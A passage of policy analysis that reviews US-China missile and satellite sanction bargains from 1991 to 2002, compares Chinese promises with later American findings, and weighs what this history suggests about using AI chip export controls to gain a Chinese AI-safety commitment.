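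Citing "the relationship between missile nonproliferation and peaceful space cooperation", the State Department (2000) said that it would resume processing satellite licences and discuss extending an agreement on commercial launches. It also waived sanctions for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, but imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers. On the same day, its spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that the transfers to Pakistan included Category I items, which was Washington's most serious finding against Chinese companies.

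Boucher warned that the waiver did not cover future transfers. On 1 September 2001 the new Bush administration imposed sanctions on China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for sending missile technology to Pakistan. American law treated every Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems or military aircraft as one "person", so sanctions on one company shut the whole country out of the satellite trade. Beijing published its export rules and the control list on 25 August 2002, 21 months after promising them and two months before a summit between Jiang and President George W. Bush.

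### What the promises were worth

| Exchange | American relief | Chinese promise | What Washington later said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Lifted the 1991 limits on computers, satellites and two companies | To follow the MTCR guidelines | Chinese companies sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan |
| 1994 | Waived the 1993 sanctions | Not to export missiles above the MTCR threshold | In 2000 it found past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, some of which may have come before 1994 |
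| 1997–98 | Put the nuclear trade agreement into effect | To start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | No clear accusation over Iran's nuclear programme |
| 2000 | Waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed processing licences | Not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish a control list | A Chinese company sent missile technology to Pakistan; the list came in 2002 |

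Senator Jesse Helms was too harsh when he wrote in July 2001, of two decades of Chinese pledges, that "none of these pledges has been honored". By 2003 China had export laws that it had lacked in 1991, and Kan describes a shift from shipping hardware to giving more ambiguous technical help. But the help continued, and in 2014 an American official still called China's economy the "primary source of supply" of high technology and materials for programmes in Iran and North Korea.

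According to Wolfsthal, China kept its missile pledges poorly because it had lived within range of other countries' missiles for years, made money from selling its own, and did not regard their spread as a serious danger. Its record on nuclear exports improved after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, and he suggests that this was because its view of nuclear proliferation had changed. If he is right, relief from sanctions could persuade Beijing to sign a pledge but could not make it care about the danger. By the same reasoning, Beijing would be more likely to keep a commitment on AI accidents than one on a risk that worries only Washington.

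The missile bargains are still the best support in the older record for the pressure claim, because Beijing stated its condition in 1991 and made its pledge when Washington agreed to meet it. High-level diplomacy could also explain the timing. Baker's trip, Qian's visit to Washington and the summits of 1997 and 2002 all took place around the time of a Chinese commitment, so China may have made some of these promises in return for the meetings. But summits alone cannot explain the condition that Chinese officials gave Baker, which was about computers and satellite parts.

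### The same conditions applied to chips

In the 1990s Washington made a specific demand. Officials on both sides could look up the MTCR's guidelines, and after 1994 they shared a threshold in kilograms and kilometres, though they had argued for about three years over whether one missile crossed it. The chip controls come with no specific demand on AI risk, and there is no agreed measure of AI's danger on which to base one. The figure of 10^26 operations in BIS's rules measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do.

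The conditions for ending the sanctions were also clear, at least on paper. The Category II sanctions lasted two years, the president could legally waive them, and Washington told Beijing what kind of agreement would end them. By contrast, the chip controls have no end date, and lifting them in return for a safety promise would defeat their stated purpose of slowing China's advanced AI. The satellite trade eventually ran into a similar problem. Once Congress believed that launches were improving Chinese missiles, it stopped seeing satellites as a harmless reward, and the president could offer less.

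China also needed American goods that it could not easily replace. Its own satellites lagged in navigation and stabilisation, according to the head of the academy that built them, and its rockets needed foreign customers. China made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002. American licensing was not the only cause of the decline, because world demand for satellites also fell after 2000. European suppliers weakened Washington's leverage. China launched a French-built satellite in 1998, and the American share of orders for commercial geostationary satellites fell from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000, according to US industry figures. No European company offers a chip comparable to Nvidia's best, so Washington's position is stronger now in that respect. But Beijing wanted the American goods in the 1990s, whereas in 2026 it has kept out most of Nvidia's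 H200s while its own chipmakers grow.

Beijing also gave up less with its promises of the 1990s than it would by limiting its own AI. The promises restricted what China sold to others but not its own arsenal, so it broke none of them when it test-fired M-9 missiles towards Taiwan in July 1995 and March 1996. The nearest equivalent in AI is Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors. A cap on the models China trains for itself would be closer to giving up its own missiles, which Washington did not ask it to do in any of these exchanges.
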